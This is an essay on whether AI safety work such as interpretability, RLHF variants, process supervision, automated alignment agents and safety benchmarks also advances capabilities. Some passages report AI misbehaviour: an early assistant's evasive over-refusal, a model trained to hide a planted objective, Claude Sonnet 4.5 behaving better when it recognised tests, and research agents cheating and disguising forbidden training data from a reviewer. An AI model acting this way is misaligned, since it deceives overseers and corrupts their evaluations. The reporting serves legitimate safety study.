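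Mamba, published in December 2023, made a larger change. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, argued that earlier state-space models failed because they treated every token the same way. They let the model compute B, C and the length of each step from the current token. In the simplest case, the update becomes

New state = (1 − g) × old state + g × current token

Here g is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token. The model ignores the token and keeps its memory when g is near 0, and replaces its memory with the token when g is near 1. It can therefore skip filler words and remember a name. Because g changes with the token, the fast training method that relied on fixed settings no longer worked, so Gu and Dao wrote a new one suited to graphics processors.

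Mamba's designers also used an induction task to explain and test the design. If "Harry Potter" appears in a text and "Harry" appears again later, the model should predict "Potter". After training on sequences of 256 tokens, Mamba solved the task on sequences of more than a million, while no other design tested succeeded beyond twice its training length. On standard language tests, a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3 percent, compared with 61.7 percent for a 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open transformer.

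H3's 2.7-billion-weight hybrid did less well in the same comparison. It averaged 58.0 percent, behind two transformers of about the same size, Pythia at 59.1 and OPT at 58.7. H3's earlier lead had depended partly on which transformer it was compared with.

In September 2023, after the release of Hyena and before that of Mamba, the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan wrote that, as far as he knew, no real capability advances had come from interpretability, "especially not any that have persisted with scaling." He was commenting on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3 whose author also thought this kind of design was unlikely to become the state of the art. Chan cited Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods with more compute usually beat designs that rely on human insight. When someone asked what the exceptions were besides attention, the reply listed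 three other standard parts of the transformer.

His claim about scale was reasonable when he made it, but later evidence counts against it. For *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), researchers mostly at Nvidia trained models with 8 billion weights on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Pure Mamba models fell behind a transformer on tasks that required copying or in-context learning, but a hybrid with attention in only 7 percent of its layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests. Nvidia then built Nemotron-H, a family of Mamba hybrids with up to 56 billion weights, about 20 times the size of the largest H3 model.

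More hybrids have followed. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) cites Olmo Hybrid and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, and *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) adds Zamba2, Falcon-H1 and Jet-Nemotron. Developers have therefore kept using this family of designs in large models. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025), hybrids do better than attention-only models on long texts and better than pure state-space models at recall. The leading companies don't publish the designs of their best models, so outsiders don't know whether those are hybrids too. The other part of Chan's claim, that the gain came from interpretability, is harder to settle.

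### How much the designs owed to interpretability

Interpretability research did influence the design of new architectures. Fu and colleagues write that work on the mechanisms of transformers informed the design of H3 and their choice of tests. They also adapted a construction from Anthropic's paper to show how a two-layer attention model could solve associative recall. Gu and Dao built Mamba from the H3 block and named induction heads as one of their two motivating tasks. But researchers credit many things as inspiration, and an acknowledgement doesn't show what they would have done without that inspiration.

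There is better evidence that the tests were useful for diagnosis. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, credits H3 as the first design to close most of the gap in language modeling between state-space layers and attention, and stresses that H3's creators had identified specific missing abilities. The tests also let a group find out in a small experiment whether a new layer was worth scaling up. *Zoology* (2023) later confirmed that the diagnosis applied to real text, attributing 82 percent of the remaining gap between attention and designs such as Hyena to recalling things mentioned earlier in the same passage.

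Researchers still rely on such tests. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) derives how large a Mamba model's state must be to remember pairs from a given vocabulary. It says that associative recall became popular because it correlates strongly with language performance. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) proves that a model with one Mamba layer and two attention layers can solve a version of the task 99 percent of the time.

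However, associative recall didn't come from interpretability. Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced it in 2016, in a paper about giving networks a short-term memory. Anthropic contributed a reason to think the task mattered for large language models. Mamba's other motivating task, selective copying, has a similar history. In this task, a model must pick out and repeat certain tokens scattered among irrelevant ones. Other researchers had used it since 2019 under a different name.

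Results on selective copying also show how much of the improvement in Mamba came after H3. A basic state-space model scored 18.3 percent, and adding H3's multiplications raised this to 57.0. Letting the basic model's settings depend on the token, without any of H3's additions, raised it to 97.0. Gu and Dao trace that idea to the gates of older recurrent networks, which have controlled what these networks keep in memory since the 1990s. H3's most direct contribution to Mamba is the overall layout of the block, including a short filter over recent tokens that serves much the same purpose as H3's short-term memory.

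The hybrids are even weaker evidence that interpretability was necessary. Harsh Mehta and colleagues had combined attention with GSS layers in June 2022, and their design did not come from the induction tests. In the H3 group's experiment, a GSS hybrid reached a perplexity of 19.8, almost the same as the H3 hybrid's 19.6 and better than the transformer's 20.6. Two attention layers made up for nearly everything GSS lacked. A developer who wanted a cheaper model could have found this by trial and error, without knowing about induction heads.

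Without Anthropic's paper, researchers would probably still have built good hybrids, perhaps some months later. Its absence would have mattered more for attention-free designs such as H3 and Mamba, because researchers had to measure the missing ability before they could fix it. But the Stanford group had been improving state-space models for years, had strong reasons to ask why they failed at language, and could have taken associative recall from the 2016 paper.

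### The argument over publishing

H3 alarmed some safety researchers before anyone knew whether its successors would work. Chan recalled that the concern on Twitter had led him and Marius Hobbhahn to write a post asking whether people should publish mechanistic interpretability research. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* considers it unlikely that H3 or Hyena will shorten timelines much. Its broader concern is that understanding a system better also helps people improve it. It calls this a strong reason not to publish most good interpretability research, and suggests learning from how military researchers share results with colleagues while keeping them from the public. It also acknowledges that secrecy would have major drawbacks, because publishing speeds up science and alignment probably needs very good interpretability.

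One commenter went further and called interpretability research as a whole harmful on balance. He argued that anyone can use a new insight to improve either capabilities or alignment, that capabilities are easier to improve, and that far more people work on them. He also found more and better papers applying interpretability to capabilities than to alignment. He blamed broad exploration of how transformers work, which he said turns up whatever is easiest to find, and wanted researchers to study narrower questions, such as how a model represents values.

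Another participant objected that capabilities being easier to improve doesn't by itself show that they gain more from each insight. If capabilities are easy to improve, developers already have many ways to do it and one more may hardly matter, whereas if alignment is hard, a single method that works could be very valuable. The participant also thought broad research was more likely than narrow research to reveal problems that nobody had known to look for.

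Chan questioned the count of papers. He said it was unfair to complain that researchers in the field had produced few alignment techniques so far, because most of them were trying to understand models thoroughly. He and others also found examples the critic had left out, including a method that makes a model more truthful by shifting its internal activity while it answers.

An interpretability researcher gave the fullest defence of openness. He thought the field was a long way from being dangerous and still had much to do. He wanted a thriving academic community and believed barriers to sharing would damage it. He also thought that drawing capabilities researchers into interpretability would be a gain in itself, since they might otherwise do work that was worse for safety. He added that junior researchers worry too much, because a first paper rarely has any effect, good or bad.

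If interpretability is too weak to advance capabilities, it may also be too weak to improve safety, which is a problem for those who defend it as harmless. One sceptic in the discussion doubted that it had done anything impressive for safety, and someone replied that the same pessimism should apply to its effect on capabilities. The argument for openness is therefore strongest while the field is young and the benefit comes from training people and building methods, and it weakens as the methods start to work.

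Anthropic takes a middle position, saying it decides case by case whether to publish. Such a review can hold back a result with an obvious commercial use, such as a trick for cheaper training. It probably would not have held back the induction heads paper, which explained existing models and proposed no new ones. A reviewer in early 2022 could not easily have foreseen that a group working on state-space models would base a test for a rival design on it. A review strict enough to block that paper would also have blocked most good interpretability papers, as the forum post recommended.

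### Interpretability as a product and as a safety check

Since 2025, companies have used interpretability more directly to change models. Goodfire, a start-up that sells tools for examining and altering the inner workings of AI systems, raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published the same month, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability for commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers need explanations for decisions. A company that can find the cause of a model's mistakes can sell a more reliable model, so the capability gain is now a commercial goal rather than a side effect.

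Some of this work steers a trained model by adjusting its internal activity. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) applies this approach to Mamba, a design that induction tests had helped to shape. It finds that Mamba also continues repeated patterns, but requires more preceding text than a transformer does because its state builds up gradually.

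Other researchers intervene during training. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues located patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery and making things up. They then fine-tuned models on data that would normally strengthen an unwanted trait, while artificially adding the pattern for that trait. Because the pattern was already present, training did less to build it into the weights, and the trait stayed weak after they stopped adding the pattern. This damaged the models' general abilities less than correcting the trait after training. The method reduces the alignment tax, so it appeals to companies for the same reason RLHF did.

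Goodfire has trained a model to make fewer false statements by using signals from inside it as a reward. This could make products more accurate, but as a participant in the RLHF debate had warned, training a model against a detector can make the detector less reliable, so developers might lose a safety check.

The clearest safety benefit so far is in auditing. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to do whatever flawed reward models rate highly, even when users would not want it, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the objective, and three found it. Those three could inspect the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. The successful teams'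 methods included a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, searches of the training data, and clever questioning. The exercise shows that inside access helps, but not how much interpretability contributed. The researchers had also planted the objective themselves, and one that arose by accident might be harder to find.

Anthropic has since used interpretability to check a model before release. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, sometimes recognised that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour in tests hard to trust. Researchers found the internal activity associated with that recognition and suppressed it. In some tests the model then behaved worse, which ordinary testing would have missed. One participant in the 2023 discussion had feared that studying a model's awareness of its situation would help someone strengthen that awareness, but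 Anthropic used the same kind of knowledge to weaken it.

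## AI-written feedback, step-by-step grading and reasoning models

The developers of RLHF expected people to eventually need AI's help to judge a model's work, and simpler forms of help than debate have since become widespread. In 2022 Anthropic had a model grade answers against written principles. In 2023 OpenAI trained a model to grade mathematical solutions step by step, and by 2026 AI agents were devising and testing safety training methods themselves. Each project had a safety rationale but could also make AI more capable or cheaper to build.

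### A model that grades by written principles

Anthropic's early assistant, trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless, often refused to discuss controversial subjects. After one objectionable question, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation, because raters had rewarded evasion. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why. They also wanted to test how much of the supervision AI could take over from humans.

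Their method starts with supervised fine-tuning on answers that a model has corrected itself:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a request designed to provoke harm. Asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
2. A prompt tells the model to identify what is harmful in its answer. It replies that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. Another prompt tells it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against the break-in.
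4. The researchers repeat the correction using other principles, then fine-tune a base model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a second model chooses between them according to a principle, such as which one a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. If the second model gives the first answer a probability of 80 percent, the reward model learns to predict 80 percent rather than 100. These graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. The remaining steps are the same as in RLHF.

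The researchers wrote 16 principles for each stage and chose among them at random. The AI model supplied all 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, but people still supplied the 135,296 helpfulness comparisons.

Anthropic had faced a trade-off with human feedback. A model trained only to be helpful also helped with dangerous requests, and training it to be harmless made it less useful. Raters found the models trained on AI feedback less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. However, this comparison favours the new method, because Bai and colleagues told raters to prefer explained refusals to evasive ones, while the older model had learned from labels collected without that instruction. New human labels collected with the instruction might have closed part of the gap. AI feedback also had the usual weakness of reward models. With too much training, the assistant became preachy and told most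 people who sent it hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

The method lowered the alignment tax and made feedback cheaper. A developer whose goals change can rewrite the principles and generate new labels without hiring anyone, and Bai and colleagues gave faster iteration as one of their motives. Developers can also use the technique for goals other than harmlessness, such as by prompting a model to judge which answer is more useful.

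Other developers soon used it that way. In 2023 Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google found that people liked summaries from a model trained on AI feedback about as much as those from one trained on human feedback. The Chinese company DeepSeek went further with its reasoning model, using AI for the helpfulness judgements that Anthropic had left to people. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward model for helpfulness trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had compared. The comparing model judged each pair four times, with the order shuffled, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear difference.

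Anthropic probably didn't bring AI-written feedback forward by long. Bai and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF already uses an AI reward model in place of a person during training. They also found that larger models more often picked the better of two answers, and expected models with more than 52 billion weights to match reward models trained on hundreds of thousands of human labels. Once such models were common, asking one to grade answers was an easy idea. Anthropic's more distinctive contribution was to put the training goals in a short list that anyone could read, which helps safety more than capability.

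### Grading every step of a solution

Suppose a model is asked which positive number squared equals 4, confuses squaring with doubling, and answers 2. A grader who checks only the final answer will reward this mistake. Checking only the answer is called outcome supervision, and grading each step of the reasoning is called process supervision.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI compared process supervision, which grades each step of a model's reasoning, with outcome supervision, which grades only the final result. They argued that process supervision is safer because it rewards reasoning that people approve of and can follow. A model rewarded only for results might learn to get the reward in ways nobody intended.

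They had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to competition problems from a collection called MATH. People then marked each step as good, bad or neutral until they reached the first mistake. This produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A reward model learned to predict the probability that each step was correct, and the score of a whole solution was the product:

Score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

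A solution with four steps scored at 95 percent each scores 81 percent overall. If one step drops to 20 percent, the overall score falls to 17 percent.

To test the reward model, the researchers generated many solutions to each problem, up to 1,860 for MATH, and submitted the one the reward model scored highest. They compared this with using a reward model trained on final answers and with taking the most common answer. They also tried all three methods on recent school and competition exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in training.

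| How the answer was chosen | 500 MATH problems | 234 newer exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| Outcome supervision | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Process supervision | 78.2% | 72.9% |

The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison on smaller models with identical data, and process supervision again did better. Part of its advantage came from not rewarding bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. Lightman and colleagues think the rest came from showing the model where each mistake was.

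They concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics. This is true of the accuracy they measured, but a program can check final answers automatically, whereas the step labels needed skilled people. In a talk that July, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman said that the team had recruited doctoral students in mathematics and physics and paid them somewhat more than teaching assistants earn. The experiment also didn't train the model that wrote the solutions. The reward model only chose among them, so the results can't show whether a model trained on step grades would reason better or more honestly. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, had found no difference in final accuracy between process and outcome supervision on easier problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to Uesato's team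 using far fewer step labels.

It is also doubtful that this was safety research with a capability side effect. Jan Leike, one of the inventors of RLHF, co-wrote the paper, and its safety argument may have been sincere. But Lightman's team, MathGen, was trying to make language models better at hard mathematical reasoning. He presented the work that way in his talk and discussed the alignment benefit only after the results.

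### Did step grading lead to reasoning models?

A reasoning model is trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the model improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more computing time for each question. It placed among the top 500 students in the United States on a qualifying exam for the national mathematics olympiad.

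OpenAI lists Hunter Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju, Karl Cobbe and Ilya Sutskever among o1's foundational contributors, and all four co-wrote the 2023 paper. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you* reports that the MathGen team is considered instrumental to OpenAI's reasoning models. But a team can carry over its experience and test problems while dropping its earlier method.

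Outsiders have disagreed about how o1 was trained. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reports that observers thought OpenAI had trained o1 on human examples of step-by-step reasoning, and links this to the 2023 paper. A Reuters report relayed by Digital Trends instead compared the project to the Self-Taught Reasoner, developed at Stanford in 2022. In that method, a model writes its own reasoning and is trained on the attempts that reach the right answer, so the method mainly uses outcomes. OpenAI has confirmed the large-scale reinforcement learning but did not disclose whether the rewards were based on steps, final answers or both.

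DeepSeek published much more about its own method. For a first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the developers took a base model and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. A program rewarded it for a correct answer in the right format and ignored the quality of the reasoning. The model tried each problem 16 times, and training compared every attempt with the others:

Advantage of an attempt = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

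If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes reasoning like that in the correct attempts more likely. Accuracy on the olympiad qualifying exam rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The model learned to write longer solutions, check its work and try other approaches, though nobody had shown it how.

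The developers avoided learned reward models for these problems because they had found that models learn to exploit them during heavy training. Their early attempts at step grading also failed. *DeepSeek-R1* gives several reasons, which *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts in a history of the project. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, and repeatedly retraining a grader that the model has learned to exploit takes a lot of resources.

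DeepSeek's success shows that a company can build a strong reasoning model without step grading. It can't show how OpenAI built o1, and it came four months after o1 had shown that long chains of thought were worth training. Still, blaming process supervision for reasoning models requires evidence that it gave OpenAI a significant head start, and the only public evidence is the overlap in staff. Other laboratories were also pursuing the general idea. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* says many of them saw a "holy grail" in combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players.

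RLHF's influence on DeepSeek is easier to trace. DeepSeek's training algorithm is a simplified version of the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, and it keeps a small penalty for drifting from a reference model. DeepSeek also trained the final R1 model with reward models for helpfulness and safety. However, the InstructGPT algorithm was a general-purpose method that OpenAI had published in 2017, with no special connection to safety.

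If process supervision did help start this line of work, much of its safety benefit was later lost. DeepSeek rewarded results, which Lightman and colleagues had warned against. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the finished model, the developers added a reward for staying in one language because people prefer reasoning they can read, even though their tests showed that this slightly reduced performance. Readable reasoning therefore had a small positive alignment tax in DeepSeek's model, whereas OpenAI had found a negative one for reasoning that people approved step by step.

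Researchers are still working on step grading, but many have replaced the human graders. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a common approach in which a program estimates the quality of a step from how often a model reaches the right answer when it continues from there. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step scores 75 percent. This is much cheaper than human grading, but it gives high scores to steps that tend to lead to correct answers, whether or not a person would endorse them. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that a learned step grader can be gamed like any other learned reward model. *LeanPRM* instead takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, which makes the grades more reliable but reduces human involvement even further.

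### Agents that do alignment research

The same combination of automatic scoring and repeated attempts can automate research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train bad behaviour out of other models. They chose ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and complying with requests disguised to get past safeguards.

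For each failure, some agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip, and posted the result where the others could build on it. They improved their methods against three to five safety tests, scored as follows:

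Gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 60 to 80 percent has closed half the gap to 100 percent. The overall score was the geometric mean across the tests, so a method that closed the whole gap on one test but none on another scored zero. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents also could not use the test questions or train on answers from a stronger model.

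The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents did better on all seven, passing the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the researchers closed 20 percent. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150.

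Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was uneven. The people submitted an idea without seeing any results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. A stronger result is that agents starting from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, before most of its usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on a simulated behaviour audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. It used about 2,400 examples, whereas Meta had collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons for its Llama 2 chat model. This comparison makes Sonnet 5 look more efficient than it was, because it had to fix only ten known failures. But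 if the result holds up, a company could prepare a new model for sale faster and more cheaply, which is how RLHF is supposed to have sped up AI.

Little in the system is specific to safety. The agents read papers, propose methods, train models and keep what scores well, and the safety tests only supply the score. Chen and colleagues have published their code, and a developer could adapt it to improve mathematical ability with fairly small changes. They expect such agents to be better suited to capability research, where feedback is easier to get. Measuring a harmful tendency that appears only after a model has worked independently for days takes many long experiments, so they worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability.

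However, publishing the code probably does little to speed up ordinary AI research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that leading models were already helping to develop their successors, and asks whether they could do as much for alignment. The main argument for the work is that if capability research is going to be automated anyway, safety research done at human speed will fall behind. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, add that alignment has far more promising ideas than people to try them. Chen and colleagues consider their tasks comparatively safe to automate because fixed tests decide whether a method works.

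Critics doubt that this will extend to the hardest parts of alignment. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much of the field consists of vague questions on which people are poor judges. Even agents with no wish to deceive could then produce convincing research with serious mistakes that nobody notices, and a company would release a dangerous model believing it was safe. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives four reasons to expect this to be worse than with human research:

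- Training and selection remove the mistakes that reviewers catch and leave the ones they miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that don't look like human ones.
- Their arguments may be too difficult for people to evaluate.
- Systems with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes.

Chen and colleagues cite this criticism and limit their claims to failures that existing tests can measure. Even with such tests, they caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a lucky score, but in some it tried to disguise forbidden training data from the reviewer. As far as the researchers could tell, none of the methods they reported came from cheating. But the reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared the agents' blind spots.

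## Should safety researchers avoid work that also improves capabilities?

AI agents that can search for safer training methods can also search for ways to make models more capable, so it would help to know in advance which safety projects are worth the risk of advancing capabilities. In mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that researchers report capability gains alongside safety gains. They wanted researchers to prefer work that improves safety relative to capabilities, because safety research should make AI safer than it would otherwise have become, and many other people were already making it more capable.

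Hendrycks and Mazeika used the example of anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. Ordinary image classifiers that are more accurate also tend to be better at this task. A researcher could therefore train a more accurate classifier, report only its anomaly detection score and call the result safety progress. But some methods improve anomaly detection without changing accuracy, and they wanted safety researchers to look for those.

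"X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" includes a checklist of 15 questions for researchers to answer about their own papers, six of them about the balance between safety and capabilities. Researchers have to describe one way their work could speed up AI. They also tick a box if the work advances tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on, or if it helps with general goals such as reasoning, efficiency, scalability, helpfulness or carrying out clear instructions. No single answer determines whether a project is worthwhile.

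Another question on the checklist is whether the method strongly reduces capabilities or economic value, because companies probably won't use a method that does unless the law requires them to. A method can therefore look bad on the checklist for making a model either much less useful or more useful. The best result is to leave usefulness about the same, which is a narrow target.

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the checklist for several existing papers, including one of their own about moral behaviour in text adventure games. To run its experiments faster, their team had modified a popular software library to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently. They admitted that this contributed to capabilities research, but left the box for general goals unticked because other tools already gave similar speed-ups. They may well be right, but many researchers could also argue that their own contributions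 are replaceable.

### How two other teams filled it in

RLHF usually treats all raters as equally reliable, although a person may judge one part of a task well and another poorly. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) studied this weakness by simulating four raters with different areas of expertise. When the program always sent each comparison to the best rater, a simulated walking robot's average score rose from 259 to 890. This shows how much better rater selection could help, but it doesn't show how to select real raters, who don't come labelled with their expertise.

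In their answers to the checklist, they wrote that learned reward models had already led to large gains in language generation, and that further improvements could hasten the dangers of advanced AI. Such models might also let people with less expertise train powerful systems for harmful purposes. But they argued that RLHF helps AI keep up on tasks that are hard to measure, such as alignment research, while ordinary training favours easily measured goals such as ad clicks. They were uncertain but expected better reward models to reduce risk overall. They doubted that the details of their project would change the mind of anyone with strong views about RLHF.

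Judging papers one at a time can miss their combined effect. Daniels-Koch and Freedman could truthfully say that an experiment with simulated robots did not advance any practical application. The same was true of most early RLHF papers, but together they led to a method that companies put into their products.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, gave a more confident answer. They recorded a model's internal activity in contrasting situations, such as when it was told to be honest or dishonest, and looked for patterns that distinguished the two. They used these patterns to detect lying and steer the model towards honesty. In the checklist, they wrote that the work did not improve general capabilities "in any broad way" because it only nudged the behaviour of a fixed model. They warned that people might worry less about AI deception and race harder to build AI.

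Their best-known result is harder to classify. Their method raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points. More correct answers make a model more useful, and several of the same researchers later concluded that TruthfulQA mostly measures general capability. The checklist answer is still defensible because the underlying model had not learned anything new. But this defense depends on how the method works, and checking it would require the steered model's scores on a range of unrelated tests.

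Self-assessment also depends on researchers foreseeing how others will use their work, and they have an interest in a favourable answer. The checklist leaves out how soon someone else would have done the same work, although Hendrycks and Mazeika considered this when they judged their own paper.

### Comparing safety scores with general capability

*Safetywashing*, a 2024 study led by Richard Ren and Steven Basart at the Center for AI Safety, replaced researchers' judgement with a statistical test. The test checks whether more capable models simply score higher on a benchmark presented as a measure of safety. If they do, a company can train a larger model and advertise its higher score as safety progress.

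To test this, the researchers needed a single measure of general capability. They built one in four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning.
2. They rescaled each test to have the same average and spread, so that no test counted for more because of its units.
3. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 tests on which the models differed most.
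4. Each model's value on that combination became its capability score.

This one number accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the models' test results. The scores ran from about −7.6 for a very small model to 4.9 for the strongest.

They then compared the order of the models by capability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation:

Correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

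Here n is the number of models. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80 percent. For comparison, American students' math scores on two rival college entrance exams have a correlation of about 82 percent, and the capability tests in the study had an average correlation of 68 percent with one another. The researchers called anything below 40 percent low.

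The table gives some of the results for chat models. A higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversations, graded by a model to match human preferences | 78.7% |
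| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks in the study were closely correlated with capability. Models that knew more about ethics generally just knew more overall, while more capable models were more sycophantic and knew more about weapons. The strongly negative results are useful because they show that ordinary progress makes some problems worse.

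The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of topic. The Brier score and the RMS calibration error are both used to measure calibration, but across chat models the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, and the calibration error only 20.1 percent. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always 60 percent confident is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 90 percent of the time and always 90 percent confident. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it gives the first model an average penalty of 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4) and the second 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1).

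Ren and colleagues concluded that verbal arguments about what counts as safety are unreliable, and that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark should report its correlation with capability. They also advised safety researchers to focus on problems that larger models won't solve by themselves. This is good advice about where extra effort is needed, but it doesn't imply that work on other problems does harm.

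### What the correlations can't show

A correlation across models describes how finished models differ from one another, but a particular method can affect a single model differently. Representation engineering raised TruthfulQA scores in a model whose size and training stayed the same, so the gain can't have come from extra pre-training, however closely the benchmark follows general capability. *Safetywashing* similarly concedes that the Brier score may be a fair measure of calibration when researchers compare methods on a single model.

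A method might also improve a benchmark that is uncorrelated with capability and still make the model more capable overall. Researchers can detect this by measuring the model's capabilities before and after applying the method, as Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed. Ren and colleagues doubted that this practice would last. Earlier researchers had designed robustness measures that controlled for capability, but later work drifted away from them because a popular benchmark pushes researchers to raise the score by the easiest route.

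A high correlation isn't evidence of a particular cause either. The companies that spend most on pre-training may also spend most on safety training, in which case their models could be more capable and safer for separate reasons.

A low correlation may only mean that a benchmark is unreliable, since even random scores would pass easily. Suppose a safety trait has a true correlation of 80 percent with capability, but only a fifth of the variation in the benchmark's scores reflects the trait and the rest is noise. The measured correlation would be about 36 percent (80 percent times the square root of 0.2), which is low enough to pass.

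Several studies from 2026 suggest that this is a practical problem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those meant to test the same capability ranked models in similar orders, while those meant to test the same safety concept often did not. The study does not attribute this to poor design, since a concept such as fairness may have several separate parts. Even so, if benchmarks for the same safety concept rank models differently, a low correlation between one of them and capability is not evidence about safety in general.

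Results for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, are similar. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) surveyed 40 benchmarks and found little agreement between four of them in how they ranked 12 models. It classed 24 of the 40 as measuring safety only, so a researcher using one of those would need a separate test to notice a capability gain. It also reported early evidence that more capable agents can be easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) points out that the 2024 study did not rerun agents under matched conditions. In its own data, the relation between refusing harmful tasks and correctly recognising harmless behaviour was close to zero, but unstable when only a few models were included.

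Other researchers question the benchmarks more directly. Yu and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found recurring gaps between the behaviour they measure and the risks they are supposed to represent. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) investigates whether HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, measures any single trait. Ren and colleagues used HarmBench for their jailbreak results, which were among their best examples of safety measures that don't rise with capability. These studies don't overturn the finding that many safety scores rise with capability, but they make it riskier to treat a low correlation as evidence that a benchmark measures safety well.

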